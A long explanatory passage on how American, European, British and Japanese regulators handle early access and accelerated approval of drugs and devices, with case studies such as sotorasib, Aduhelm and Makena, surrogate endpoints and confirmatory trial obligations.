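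When a treatment suits only one person, early access cannot draw volunteers away from a trial, because no trial exists. But nobody has tested the treatment's safety in people either, so the patient and doctor can only guess at the odds. In February 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on developing such therapies based on a "plausible mechanism". Rep. Harshbarger, in a summary of a proposed federal law, objects that the agency could withdraw guidance at any time. A Senate bill that followed in June covers therapies that cannot undergo phase 1 trials, according to Sen. Ron Johnson's *Sen. Johnson Introduces Right to Try for Individualized Treatments Act* (2026).

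Montana no longer requires patients to have an unmet need. According to the law firm Duane Morris (2025), a 2023 law opened the state's programme to patients regardless of their medical condition but did not say how the state would license clinics. A second law, signed in May 2025, created licensed "experimental treatment centers", which can sell nearly any drug that has been through a phase 1 trial. Gizmodo's *Montana Becomes the Right to Try Anything State* reports that supporters hope to attract medical tourists, especially for drugs that might extend life.

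Montana proposed 25 rules for its experimental treatment centres in April 2026 (Norton and Chan, *Montana’s Draft Rules for Experimental Treatment Centers Under SB 535*, 2026). By September it had cleared its first therapy, a combination of sound and antihistamines intended to reverse hearing loss (Reason, *Montana is trying to break the FDA's monopoly on experimental treatments*, 2026).

Montana's system offers early access without weighting it by benefit. Some customers will still make a reasonable choice, but the law no longer limits access to the severely ill, for whom a drug that has only completed phase 1 is most likely to be worth the risk.

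### The company as gatekeeper

Neither expanded access nor Right to Try obliges a company to supply a drug. In *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim*, Lurie says companies are "by far" more likely than the FDA to refuse requests. A company must publish its policy on requests by the time it starts a phase 2 or phase 3 trial, or sooner if the drug receives certain special designations, but having a policy doesn't commit it to granting any request.

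Polak, Cucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Evidence from Expanded Access Use of Rare Disease Medicines*, note that companies have turned down requests to avoid jeopardising trial enrolment. This protects other patients, and is a good reason to refuse, if the trial would otherwise take much longer. Cost also matters, because most companies supply the drug free, although American rules let them recover direct costs such as manufacturing and shipping.

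A company may also worry that if a very sick patient dies after taking its drug, the FDA will count the death against the drug. This fear seems exaggerated. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found only two cases in which side effects during expanded access led the FDA to suspend testing, according to Pink Sheet's *Expanded Access*. The FDA now says it does not intend to refuse approval solely because of such an event, and that it knows of no drug that has failed to win approval for this reason.

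When requests exceed supply, someone has to choose among patients who all qualify. If company staff decide case by case, a patient with a publicity campaign or a well-connected doctor has an advantage. In 2015 Johnson & Johnson set up a bioethics panel led by Arthur Caplan of New York University to develop its policy on access to experimental drugs. The panel was advisory, so the company kept the final decision. An independent panel can judge every request by the same medical criteria without seeing patients' names, but it cannot make a company produce more of the drug.

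A lottery is another way to prevent favouritism. In 2020 Novartis used one to distribute up to 100 free doses of Zolgensma, a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, among young children in countries that had not yet approved it.

But a simple lottery ignores differences in expected benefit. Suppose a company has 20 courses of a drug and 100 eligible patients. Thirty of them would gain two years of life each on average, and the other 70 would gain half a year. A draw among all 100 would produce an expected 20 × (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 19 years of life, while a draw among only the 30 would produce 40. If doctors can tell the two groups apart, the company should therefore set a threshold for expected benefit and draw lots among the patients above it. If they can't, a draw among all 100 does just as well and is harder to manipulate.

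### Which hospitals can help

A patient also needs a doctor who knows that expanded access exists and a hospital that can handle the request. *National landscape assessment of academic medical center support for expanded access* (Gravelin, Adamo and colleagues, 2022) surveyed American teaching hospitals in 2019 and 2020. Of the 44 that reported whether they helped doctors with requests, 39 offered some help. Even so, the obstacle respondents mentioned most often was doctors' poor knowledge of the process. Help also tended to stop once the application was submitted, and only 27 percent offered support with collecting data.

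Use was concentrated as well. Thirteen of the centres reported 199 single-patient cases for 2018, equivalent to about a tenth of the 1,912 single-patient submissions the FDA received that fiscal year. Nearly all the hospitals in the survey belonged to a federally funded network that supports clinical research, so smaller hospitals probably do worse. Pink Sheet's *Expanded Access*, a trade-press article, reports that academic centres still submit the vast majority of requests to the FDA's special assistance programme for cancer. Two people with the same disease and prospects can therefore have very different chances of getting a drug, depending on where they are treated.

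Ireland had a similar problem. Cronin, Ronayne and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of expanded access programs for systemic anticancer therapy*, found that access at three hospitals in Cork depended on doctors' initiative and patients' motivation, because no national list of programmes existed. Between 2011 and 2021 the hospitals obtained approval for 205 patients and treated 193 of them. Others died or became too ill before they could start. Irish cancer specialists have since created a national list, a cheap remedy that other countries could copy.

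### The British scheme

Britain makes more of the decision once for each drug, rather than for each patient. Under the Early Access to Medicines Scheme, which began in April 2014, a company asks the medicines regulator to designate its drug a promising innovative medicine, then applies for a scientific opinion. A positive opinion can bring the drug to patients about 12 to 18 months before it is licensed. Cronin and colleagues report that by April 2022 the regulator had given 45 positive opinions on 60 applications. That 75 percent rate is not directly comparable with the FDA's 98.5 percent, because the British regulator assesses a drug for a whole group of patients, while most American requests concern one person. The company still decides whether to supply each British patient. It also pays £25,643 to take part, whereas France is willing to pay for early treatment. Polak and colleagues warn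 that such costs may discourage companies from offering access, and that firms with few resources may favour countries with simpler procedures.

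## Approval on weaker evidence for serious conditions

Under expanded access, someone has to request the drug for a particular patient or group. Once the FDA approves a drug, the company can advertise it, any doctor can prescribe it, and insurers are much more likely to pay for it. Early approval therefore gets a drug to many more people than expanded access does, and is harder to reverse.

To approve a drug, the FDA ordinarily requires "substantial evidence" that it has the effect its maker claims. By law, this evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and the FDA long took the plural to mean at least two convincing trials. Since 1997 it has also been allowed to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as data on how the drug works. It often used this exception for cancer and rare diseases. About half of the drugs it approved in 2025 were supported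 by a single phase 3 trial, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026).

In February 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who headed its biologics centre, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default for all drugs, including those for common diseases. They kept the option of requiring a second trial, for instance when the first measured only a surrogate endpoint.

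The change affects the incentives that Bates and colleagues modelled. If final trials cost $50 million and the FDA requires two successes, a company profits on average from testing a drug it knows to be useless only when approval is worth more than $80 billion. If the FDA requires one success, that threshold falls to $2 billion. Requiring confirmatory evidence as well should raise the threshold, but Arnold & Porter point out that Makary and Prasad did little more than list examples of what would count. In June, the FDA released a revised draft of its main guidance on the subject, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

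### What accelerated approval requires

To qualify for accelerated approval, a drug must treat a serious condition, offer a meaningful advantage over available therapy, and affect an endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit.

The first requirement applies to the drug's purpose as well as the disease. A cream for a minor rash would not qualify just because the rash occurs in people with a fatal illness.

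The second condition depends on which treatments count as available. The FDA normally counts a treatment if it has approved it for the same use and American doctors currently regard it as standard. A new drug can have an advantage over that treatment by working better, causing fewer serious side effects, or helping people who cannot take it. A drug with accelerated approval generally doesn't count as available until its maker has verified the benefit. This rule stops the first unproven drug from shutting out better ones, but it also lets several unproven drugs enter the market for the same unmet need.

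The endpoint can be a surrogate or an intermediate clinical endpoint. An intermediate clinical endpoint measures something patients feel, but earlier than the outcome that matters most. In 2004, for example, the FDA approved natalizumab for multiple sclerosis because it reduced relapses over about one year, while the trials continued, to test whether the effect lasted for two.

Under accelerated approval, a company still needs substantial evidence that its drug affects the surrogate. It can leave open only whether that effect will help patients. Suppose reviewers are 95 percent sure that a drug shrinks tumours, and 60 percent sure that shrinking them this way prolongs life. If the drug has no other way to prolong life, they should be 57 percent sure that it prolongs life. A larger trial of tumour shrinkage could raise the 95 percent but not the 60 percent.

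In the earlier example, 57 percent would be enough for severely ill patients but not for mildly ill patients. The law similarly requires the FDA to consider how severe and rare the condition is and what other treatments exist. It does not define "reasonably likely" as a specific probability, so two reviewers can agree on all the data and still disagree about approval. The best-known dispute of this kind concerned Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in 2021 because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain.

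### One cancer drug, from scans to label

Amgen's lung cancer drug sotorasib shows how the process works. It blocks a mutated form of KRAS, a protein that drives tumour growth and belongs to the protein family that daraxonrasib targets. The mutation, called G12C, occurs in about one in eight non-small-cell lung cancers.

The approval was based on a single-arm trial, in which every patient took sotorasib. The FDA assessed effectiveness in 124 patients whose cancer had worsened after immunotherapy, platinum chemotherapy or both. Independent radiologists measured the tumours on repeated scans. A patient counted as a responder if the combined diameter of the measured tumours fell by at least 30 percent and a later scan confirmed the reduction.

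About 45 patients, or 36 percent, responded by that definition, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 28 to 45 percent. The median response lasted 10 months, and 58 percent of responses lasted at least six months.

Advanced lung tumours very rarely shrink that much on their own, so sotorasib almost certainly caused the responses, even though the trial had no control group. Showing that the drug prolonged life would have required one, because patients fit enough to join a trial may live longer than others whatever they take.

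The FDA also had to judge whether sotorasib was better than existing options. One was the chemotherapy drug docetaxel combined with ramucirumab, to which 23 percent of patients had responded in its main trial. The low end of the confidence interval for sotorasib's response rate was above that figure. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the trials enrolled different patients and the earlier one did not select for the mutation.

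The FDA granted accelerated approval on May 28, 2021. The label limits the drug to adults with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer who have already had at least one systemic treatment and whose tumours carry the mutation according to an approved test. According to the label, which includes no claim that patients live longer, the approval is based on response rate and duration of response, and continued approval may depend on a confirmatory trial.

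The right dose was uncertain too. The labeled dose is 960 milligrams a day, but the FDA required Amgen to find out whether a lower dose would work as well. Doctors had faced the same question with AZT three decades earlier.

### Why a correlation is not enough

A drug that shrinks more tumours doesn't necessarily prolong more lives, even though patients whose tumours shrink usually live longer than those whose tumours don't.

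In 2015 Gideon Blumenthal and colleagues at the FDA used 14 lung cancer trials with 12,567 patients to test whether a drug's effect on response rates predicts its effect on survival. Within the trials, patients who responded lived longer than those who didn't. But across trials, differences in the effect on response explained only 9 percent of the variation in the effect on survival, compared with 89 percent of the variation in the effect on progression. The link with survival may look weaker than it is because patients in the control groups could often switch to the new drug once their cancer progressed.

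A hypothetical example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose that responders live 20 months on average and other patients live eight, and that a new drug raises the response rate from 10 to 36 percent. If shrinking a tumour causes the 12-month difference, the drug raises average survival by 0.26 × 12 = 3.1 months. But the patients who responded before the new drug may have had slow-growing tumours and would have lived 20 months anyway. The drug could then shrink tumours in a further 26 percent of patients without extending anyone's life. If its side effects shortened each patient's life by a month, patients would be worse off even though the response rate had more than tripled.

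After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats. Doctors reasonably expected the drugs to save lives and prescribed them widely. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then randomly assigned patients to one of the drugs or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs had harmed patients in a way that couldn't be detected from the surrogate measure, the suppression of irregular beats.

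A good surrogate therefore has to be part of the process by which the disease harms the patient, and most of the drug's effects, good and bad, have to act through it. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test in 1989, which requires that once researchers know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient had should not help them predict the clinical outcome. Few surrogates can pass it. Blumenthal and colleagues used a more practical test, which compares many randomised trials to see whether larger effects on the surrogate go with larger effects on the clinical endpoint. A surrogate can also pass for one class of drugs and fail for another, since a new class may have different side effects.

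The FDA can grant ordinary approval based on a validated surrogate, which has been shown to predict clinical benefit, and accelerated approval based on one that is only reasonably likely to predict it. Its draft guidance on treatments for very small groups of patients, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), ties the judgement to the surrogate's role in the "causal pathway of the disease" and to how the drug affects the disease process. Reviewers often have only this kind of biological knowledge about a new surrogate, because a comparison across trials requires completed trials. As the heart drugs showed, such knowledge is weaker evidence than that comparison.

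### Randomised trials in oncology

In March 2023 the FDA said in draft guidance on accelerated approval for cancer drugs that it preferred randomised trials to single-arm trials like sotorasib's. It listed several weaknesses of single-arm trials. They are usually small, so they can miss uncommon side effects. Reviewers can't interpret survival or time to progression without a control group, and comparisons with older trials can mislead because patients and care change. A single-arm trial also makes it hard to tell what each drug in a combination contributes.

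The draft suggested using one randomised trial both to support accelerated approval and to confirm the drug's benefit. Researchers would measure response rate early, and the FDA could grant accelerated approval on that result. The same patients would stay in the trial until researchers could tell whether the drug helped them live longer or go longer without progression. Patients would be randomised before the drug reached the market, while they still had a reason to accept random assignment. The FDA still allowed single-arm trials where a randomised one is impractical, for example in a very rare cancer.

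In a second draft, from August 2025, the FDA recommended that every randomised cancer trial collect data on overall survival and check them for signs of harm, even when survival is not the main endpoint. These checks would catch a drug that delays progression but shortens life, if enough patients stay in the trial for long enough. They can't help with drugs approved on single-arm evidence alone.

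### The European test

The European Union's conditional marketing authorisation, which dates in its present form from 2006, covers medicines for seriously debilitating or life-threatening diseases, medicines for rare diseases, and medicines for public health emergencies. The applicant must satisfy four conditions:

- The benefits outweigh the risks on the evidence so far.
- The company will probably be able to provide comprehensive data later.
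- The medicine meets an unmet need.
- The benefit to public health of having the medicine immediately outweighs the risk of acting before all the data are in.

The unmet need condition resembles the American one. It is met if no satisfactory treatment is authorised in the EU, or if the new medicine offers a major therapeutic advantage over authorised treatments. The main difference is in what evidence can be missing.

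| | US accelerated approval | EU conditional authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence at entry | Substantial evidence of an effect on a surrogate or intermediate endpoint | Incomplete clinical data that still show a positive balance of benefit and risk |
| What may remain uncertain | Whether that effect will bring clinical benefit | Any part of the clinical evidence, such as how long the benefit lasts |
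| Plans for later evidence | The FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way | The company must be likely to deliver comprehensive data |

In December 2020 the EU gave the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine conditional authorisation after a randomised trial with about 44,000 participants. The trial had counted cases of illness rather than relying on a surrogate measure, but it had followed people for only a few months. American accelerated approval is mainly for drugs tested on surrogate measures, so it would have been a poor fit, and the United States used a separate emergency power. In a declared emergency the EU can also accept incomplete laboratory and manufacturing data.

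Many drugs would qualify under either system. Sotorasib received European conditional authorisation in January 2022, about seven months after its American approval. But the EU's fourth condition has no exact American counterpart. It requires regulators to weigh the harm from delaying a drug against the harm from approving it wrongly, as the earlier calculation did for current and future patients. The regulations don't specify how to measure either harm, so regulators have to use their judgement. A European conditional authorisation lasts only a year unless regulators renew it, while an American accelerated approval has no expiry date.

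### Devices for small groups of patients

Before selling a high-risk medical device in the United States, a manufacturer must normally provide "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective. The Humanitarian Device Exemption waives the effectiveness requirement for devices that treat or diagnose conditions affecting no more than 8,000 people a year in the country. The manufacturer must instead show that the device poses no unreasonable or significant risk of illness or injury, and that its probable benefit outweighs its risks. The exemption is available only if no comparable device is already on the market with ordinary approval.

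"Probable benefit" is a lower standard than the one for accelerated approval of drugs, since the company doesn't have to prove an effect on any endpoint. Other limits partly compensate for the weaker evidence. A hospital's institutional review board or another local committee must approve the use of the device, except in emergencies. The manufacturer also can't charge more than its costs, with some exceptions, mainly for children's devices.

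In 2009 the FDA used the exemption for Reclaim, a Medtronic brain implant for people with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder that other treatments had not helped. It reviewed data on 26 patients, whose symptoms had fallen by an average of 40 percent after a year. Joseph Fins, Helen Mayberg and colleagues objected in *Health Affairs* in 2011 that the exemption had let the manufacturer bypass an adequately sized trial, putting patients at risk and losing a chance to learn. Their objection is strong because obsessive-compulsive disorder is common, and only the most severe, treatment-resistant cases are few enough to meet the exemption's numerical limit. A manufacturer can therefore reduce the evidence it needs by defining a smaller group of patients, even when researchers could have recruited enough patients for a proper trial.

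The Breakthrough Devices Program, which Congress created in 2016, covers devices that could treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively. A device must also meet one of four conditions: it uses breakthrough technology, it has no approved alternative, it offers significant advantages over the alternatives, or its availability is in patients' best interests. A company whose device is designated gets frequent meetings with FDA staff, early agreement on what data to collect, and priority review.

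A device with a breakthrough designation must still meet the ordinary standard for authorisation before a company can sell it. However, the FDA can let the company collect some of the data after release if the benefits justify the added uncertainty. By the autumn of 2024, the FDA had designated more than 1,000 devices and authorised fewer than 150 of them. The gap is unsurprising because companies can apply while a device is still in development, but patients and investors shouldn't take the word "breakthrough" as a finding that the device works.

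### Treatments for one patient or a few

Even the humanitarian exemption is designed for a group of patients who have the same condition and can use the same product. Some genetic diseases don't fit this model because each family may have a different mutation. In early 2025 a baby known as KJ received the first personalised gene-editing therapy, which doctors and scientists had designed to correct a mutation that left him unable to clear ammonia from his blood. Single-patient expanded access allowed the team to treat KJ, but it gave no company a way to license and sell such therapies for children with other mutations.

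*FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway* (Prasad and Makary, 2025) proposed the plausible mechanism pathway in November 2025. The FDA's February 2026 draft guidance replaced the word "pathway" with "framework", which reflects the law. As Arnold & Porter explain, the draft creates no new type of approval and keeps the requirement for substantial evidence. It describes how a developer might meet that requirement with very few patients.

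The framework is meant for severely debilitating or life-threatening diseases with a known biological cause, where a randomised trial typically isn't feasible. The FDA concentrates on two kinds of treatment: gene editing, which changes a patient's DNA, and RNA-based drugs, which alter how cells use the instructions in a gene. A developer has to do five things:

1. Identify the specific abnormality that causes the disease.
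2. Design a treatment that acts on that abnormality or close to it.
3. Show how the disease normally progresses without treatment, known as its natural history.
4. Confirm that the treatment hit its target.
5. Show that patients improved, or that the disease took a better course.

The first human study can also be the main evidence for approval. Because it has no control group, the developer compares each patient's condition after treatment with their condition before it and with the usual course of the untreated disease. The FDA therefore wants developers to start observing patients as soon as they identify them, while the treatment is still being prepared. Laboratory data showing that the treatment works as intended can serve as the confirmatory evidence.

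The strength of evidence from a few treated patients depends heavily on how well doctors know the disease's natural history, meaning its course without treatment. Suppose all three patients given a treatment improve. If only 5 percent of untreated patients ever improve that much, the chance of three improvements from a useless treatment is 0.05³, or about 0.01 percent, which is lower than the chance of a useless treatment passing two ordinary trials. But if the records missed milder cases and the true figure is 30 percent, the chance is 2.7 percent. The calculation also assumes that developers report every patient they treat. A few rapid, dramatic recoveries from a disease that never improves on its own are convincing, but a few cases of slower decline in a variable disease may not be. The FDA therefore asks for robust natural history data when a treatment's effects aren't obvious.

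Developers can also extend an approval to mutations that no trial patient had. A gene-editing treatment contains a guide RNA, which directs the editing tool to the right place in the DNA, and developers can replace the guide while keeping the rest. Under FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), a second draft guidance issued on October 27, a developer defines in advance which parts of the treatment may vary. A new version within those limits counts as a manufacturing change and may need no new clinical trial, according to *FDA Proposes a Path for Personalized Gene Editing*, a summary by the Michigan industry association MichBio. The developer must still test each combination of guide and editor for unintended edits.

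Safety data will be limited when these treatments reach the market, so the FDA expects to require more data after approval. For gene editing, this may include long-term follow-up for delayed harms. Developers may also have to keep measuring effectiveness if the benefit could fade. For an accelerated approval, the agency generally wants the confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants one. Arnold & Porter note that the draft gives few details about how the safety follow-up would work, which is a significant omission for treatments that may permanently change a patient's DNA.

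### Too wide or too narrow

Critics disagree about whether the framework covers too many patients or too few. Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe of the University of Pennsylvania support it for treatments that suit one patient or a handful. Their comment to the agency, Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), warns that FDA leaders have described a much broader policy. Prasad and Makary wrote in their article that the route would be open to common diseases with unmet need, and Tracy Beth Høeg, as head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency would not limit it to ultra-rare ones. Fernandez Lynch and Joffe also object that the FDA broke its own rules for issuing guidance by announcing the policy in a medical journal.

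When the plan appeared, Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen took a similar view of its scope. He considered the plan appropriate for individual patients whose diseases have well-understood causes (Gardner and Lim, 2025, *What the shutdown's end means for FDA*).

Patient groups told the FDA that its draft framework's demand for a "well-characterized natural history" is vague and could exclude many rare diseases, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help*. The International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, whose members study the effects of medicines in large populations, found the draft unclear about which data would count. It asked whether records of a patient's own earlier disease course would be enough, or whether developers need records from other patients (ISPE, 2026).

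The concern about common diseases is the stronger of the two objections to the framework's scope. Researchers could run a randomised trial for a common disease, though not for one that affects three people, and later patients would lose the results of that trial. The patient groups have also identified a real problem, but weakening the natural history requirement would remove the main protection against mistaking luck for a treatment effect. Paying for patient registries, which record how a disease progresses, would help these patients while keeping that protection, though it would take time they may not have.

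The February guidance was still a draft in June, and the comment period for the October draft closed on November 27. Neither binds the FDA or developers. In October the agency began a wider Rare Disease Framework Initiative, intended to fit its requirements to the disease, the product and the available evidence. In FDA's *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (2026), acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas promises to maintain the "highest safety and effectiveness standards" while doing so. For now, a developer with a treatment for a single mutation has to agree with FDA reviewers on how much evidence is enough, case by case.

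## The evidence owed after approval and what happens when it fails

A company that receives early approval still owes the regulator evidence, and it may have a financial reason to deliver it slowly. Suppose a drug earns $200 million a year and has a 40 percent chance of failing its confirmatory trial, the study meant to show whether the expected benefit is real. If failure means losing the market, each year of delay is worth 0.4 × $200 million = $80 million to the company on average. An early success is worth less, because the company is already selling the drug. Many companies finish quickly anyway, partly because doctors and insurers prefer a proven drug, but a regulator that wants the evidence on time needs a way to make delay expensive.

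### How each obligation binds

| Instrument | What the company owes | What happens if it doesn't deliver |
|---|---|---|
| US confirmatory trial | A trial that tests clinical benefit | The approval continues until the FDA withdraws it |
| Registry | Records of how treated patients fare | Depends on the approval or payment that requires the registry |
| EU specific obligations | Named studies by set dates | The authorisation ends unless regulators renew it each year |
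| Medicare's coverage with evidence development | Data from a study or registry | Medicare doesn't pay for treatment outside it |
| Japan's time-limited approval | Proof of benefit within an initial term of up to seven years, which the government can extend | The approval lapses |

In the United States, a regulator has to act to remove an unproven drug, so delay benefits the company, whereas in Japan the company has to act to keep the drug on the market. The European system, with its yearly renewals, is between the two.

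Registries are most useful for finding rare or delayed harms. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median trial behind the cancer approvals it examined had only 130 patients. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 500, a trial of that size has a 23 percent chance of including at least one case, while a registry of 2,000 patients has a 98 percent chance. Registries are much less useful for showing benefit, because the patients who get a new drug may differ from those who don't.

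Coverage with evidence development ties the requirement for further evidence to payment instead of approval. Medicare, the public insurer for Americans aged 65 and over, pays for a treatment only if the patients who receive it take part in a study or registry. In 2022 it applied this rule to the Alzheimer's antibodies that clear amyloid plaques, starting with Aduhelm. Medicare would pay for an antibody with accelerated approval only within a randomised trial, while a registry could be enough for one with ordinary approval.

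Kaltenboeck and colleagues recount that critics objected that Medicare was breaking precedent by refusing unconditional coverage of an approved drug, and was demanding clinical data that the FDA had not required. The objection has some force, since patients far from a trial site lost access to a legal drug. But the FDA had decided only that the company could sell Aduhelm. Medicare had to decide whether the public should pay for it, which was a very different question at the initial price of $56,000 a year.

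The rule had mixed results. A rival antibody, lecanemab, won ordinary approval in July 2023 after a trial with clinical results, and Medicare then covered it through a registry. Biogen dropped Aduhelm and stopped its confirmatory trial, and the approval ended in November 2024, according to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026* (2026). Restricting payment spared patients an unproven drug and taxpayers its cost. It probably also gave Biogen less reason to finish the trial, so nobody learned whether Aduhelm works.

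### The American reform of 2022

The Aduhelm dispute helped persuade Congress to pass the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA) in December 2022. The FDA had always required confirmatory trials, but FDORA changed the rules that had let companies start them late, report on them once a year, and demand a hearing if the agency tried to withdraw the drug.

The FDA must now set conditions for the trial no later than the day it approves the drug. According to FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), these may include enrolment targets and a completion date. The agency can also insist that the trial be under way before approval. In FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), the agency proposes three tests for this:

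- The completion date is realistic for a company working diligently.
- The company's progress and plans make that date credible.
- The trial has begun to enrol patients.

A trial that has been planned but not started would fail the third test. If the FDA expects patients to stop volunteering once they can buy the drug, it may require the company to finish enrolment before approval. It may also waive the rule, for example when the disease is very rare or when researchers can test a vaccine only during an outbreak.

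After approval, the company must report its progress every 180 days, and the FDA must publish the reports in a searchable form. Older provisions, in the section after *Manufacturing changes* in the U.S. Code, apply if a company misses its deadline without a satisfactory reason. The FDA must then publish a statement saying so, and it can require the company to tell doctors which questions remain unanswered.

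The FDA can use the faster withdrawal procedure on any of four grounds: the company has not pursued the trial diligently, the trial has failed to verify the benefit, other evidence shows that the drug's safety or effectiveness has not been established, or the company has advertised the drug misleadingly. The FDA sends a notice explaining the proposed withdrawal and invites public comment, normally for 30 days. The company can meet the commissioner or a delegate, and can appeal in writing to someone who had no part in the proposal. It can also ask for an advisory committee to consider the matter if none has yet done so. These steps replaced a hearing that worked more like a court case.

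The FDA has missed its own deadlines under the Act. Congress wanted draft guidance on the new procedure within 18 months, by the end of June 2024, but the agency published it that December. Mondaq's *FDA announces draft guidance for industry regarding accelerated approval* notes that comments closed on February 4, 2025. The final version was due a year after that, but FDA's *Accelerated Approval* (2024), the web page for the document, still lists it as a draft. Companies must comply with the Act even without final guidance, but they are less certain about what counts as diligence.

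### How the FDA has used its new powers

The rule on starting confirmatory trials early seems to have taken hold quickly. Ten of 11 novel drugs and biological products given accelerated approval in 2023 had such trials under way or complete, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Should Explain Why An Ongoing Trial Is Not Required*. The exception was a vaccine for a tropical disease. Experts at a National Academies meeting asked the FDA to explain each exception publicly, which would take little effort and make favouritism easier to spot.

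A harder exception came in September 2025, when the FDA approved elamipretide for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that weakens the heart and affects fewer than 150 living Americans. The manufacturer had planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval, so it could not easily start the trial first. The FDA approved the drug on condition that enrolment begin in early 2026. That was reasonable for so small a group of patients, but it gave up the leverage that the 2022 reform was supposed to provide.

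The agency has also extended deadlines. In 2021 the FDA approved Amgen's lung cancer drug sotorasib because it shrank tumours. Amgen later completed a randomised trial, but the FDA did not consider the result reliable enough for full approval and ordered another trial, due by February 2028. Doctors could therefore be prescribing sotorasib for almost seven years before anyone confirms that it helps patients live longer or better.

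In 2025, the FDA bypassed its usual procedure. After patients died of liver failure, it demanded that Sarepta, which had several overdue trials, stop shipping its gene therapy for muscular dystrophy. Parents protested, and the agency soon allowed shipments to resume for children who could still walk. Kaltenboeck and colleagues see this as a reason to follow the ordinary steps, which give patients time to comment and prepare.

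FDORA can explain only part of the recent rise in withdrawals. *Withdrawn*, the FDA's list of cancer uses that have lost accelerated approval, had 31 entries in November 2024. Twenty-three dated from 2021 or later, but 14 of those came before FDORA became law. In 2021, the FDA began using its existing powers to review cancer approvals with disappointing trials. Political attention and a determined cancer office may have mattered as much as the new statute.

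### How often the proof arrives

In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials and found that 35 had trials past their original completion dates. Some delays are understandable because rare diseases have few patients and cancers can take years to progress. Hilzenrath (2026) found in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that many of the studies the FDA orders after approval are still behind schedule or overdue.

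Three counts give an idea of how accelerated approvals turn out. Two cover every disease, and the third covers only cancer uses approved by 2022.

| Approvals counted | Converted to full approval | Withdrawn | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 278, to the end of 2021 | 139 | 32 | 107 |
| 344, to the end of 2024 | 189 | 45 | 110 |
| 166 cancer uses, to August 2024 | 102 | 30 | 34 |

The middle row comes from Friends of Cancer Research's *30 years of accelerated approval trends timelines and impact*. Of the 278 approvals in the top row, 139 converted, in a median of 3.2 years. Because that median leaves out the approvals that hadn't converted, it makes the system look faster than it is. Only about 70 of the 278, or a quarter, had converted within 3.2 years, although some were too recent to have had that long.

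*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined the 102 converted cancer uses more closely. In 34 of them, or 33 percent, the confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer. Only 35 trials had reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement. The FDA can convert an approval because a drug delays progression, so full approval doesn't mean that a cancer drug prolongs life. The other 68 uses may still have value, because some trials were too small to detect a survival benefit and in others the control patients switched to the new drug.

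The drugs that prolonged life converted sooner, after a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 for the rest. Large effects show up earlier, and a company with good results has reason to file quickly. By 3.7 years after approval, at least three-quarters of the uses with a survival benefit had converted, but only half of the others had. Among those still waiting, at most about one in five would show a survival benefit, compared with one in three at the start. Counting the uses that the FDA eventually withdrew would lower the odds further. A doctor could reasonably treat a long-overdue trial as mild evidence against the drug.

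Conversion was also faster when the confirmatory trial was already running at approval, taking a median of 2.78 years rather than 5.59. The difference supports FDORA's main idea, that these trials should start before approval, although companies with the strongest drugs may also be the ones that start early.

In the companion study, Tibau and colleagues counted 31 withdrawals and found a similar pattern. Withdrawal took a median of 3.81 years when a confirmatory trial was running at approval and 7.31 years when none was. Nine of the 31 uses were withdrawn because confirmatory data never arrived. Uses whose early results scored low on a European scale of clinical benefit had more than four times the odds of later withdrawal. Drugs aimed at a specific genetic change in the tumour had lower odds.

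### Makena's twelve years

Makena, a hormone injection intended to prevent premature birth, shows how long a failed drug could stay on the market under the old rules. The FDA approved it in February 2011. In a trial of 463 women who had previously given birth early, 37 percent of those on the drug delivered before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent on placebo. The agency accepted fewer early births as a sign that babies would be healthier, and required a larger trial to check whether they were.

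That trial enrolled about 1,700 women and reported its results in 2019. Births before 35 weeks occurred in 11.0 percent of the drug group and 11.5 percent of the placebo group, and babies in the drug group were no healthier. An advisory committee voted 9 to 7 that year for withdrawal. The FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the manufacturer demanded a hearing.

The manufacturer argued that Makena might still help American women at high risk of early birth, because most women in the second trial lived outside the United States and had a lower risk. It wanted to keep selling the drug while it studied the high-risk group. FDA staff replied that they could find no group of women in the data who clearly benefited. The dispute was mainly over who should bear the uncertainty. The manufacturer's argument was a fair reason to run another trial but a weak reason to keep selling the drug, because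 the second trial was almost four times as large as the first and did not show the expected benefit.

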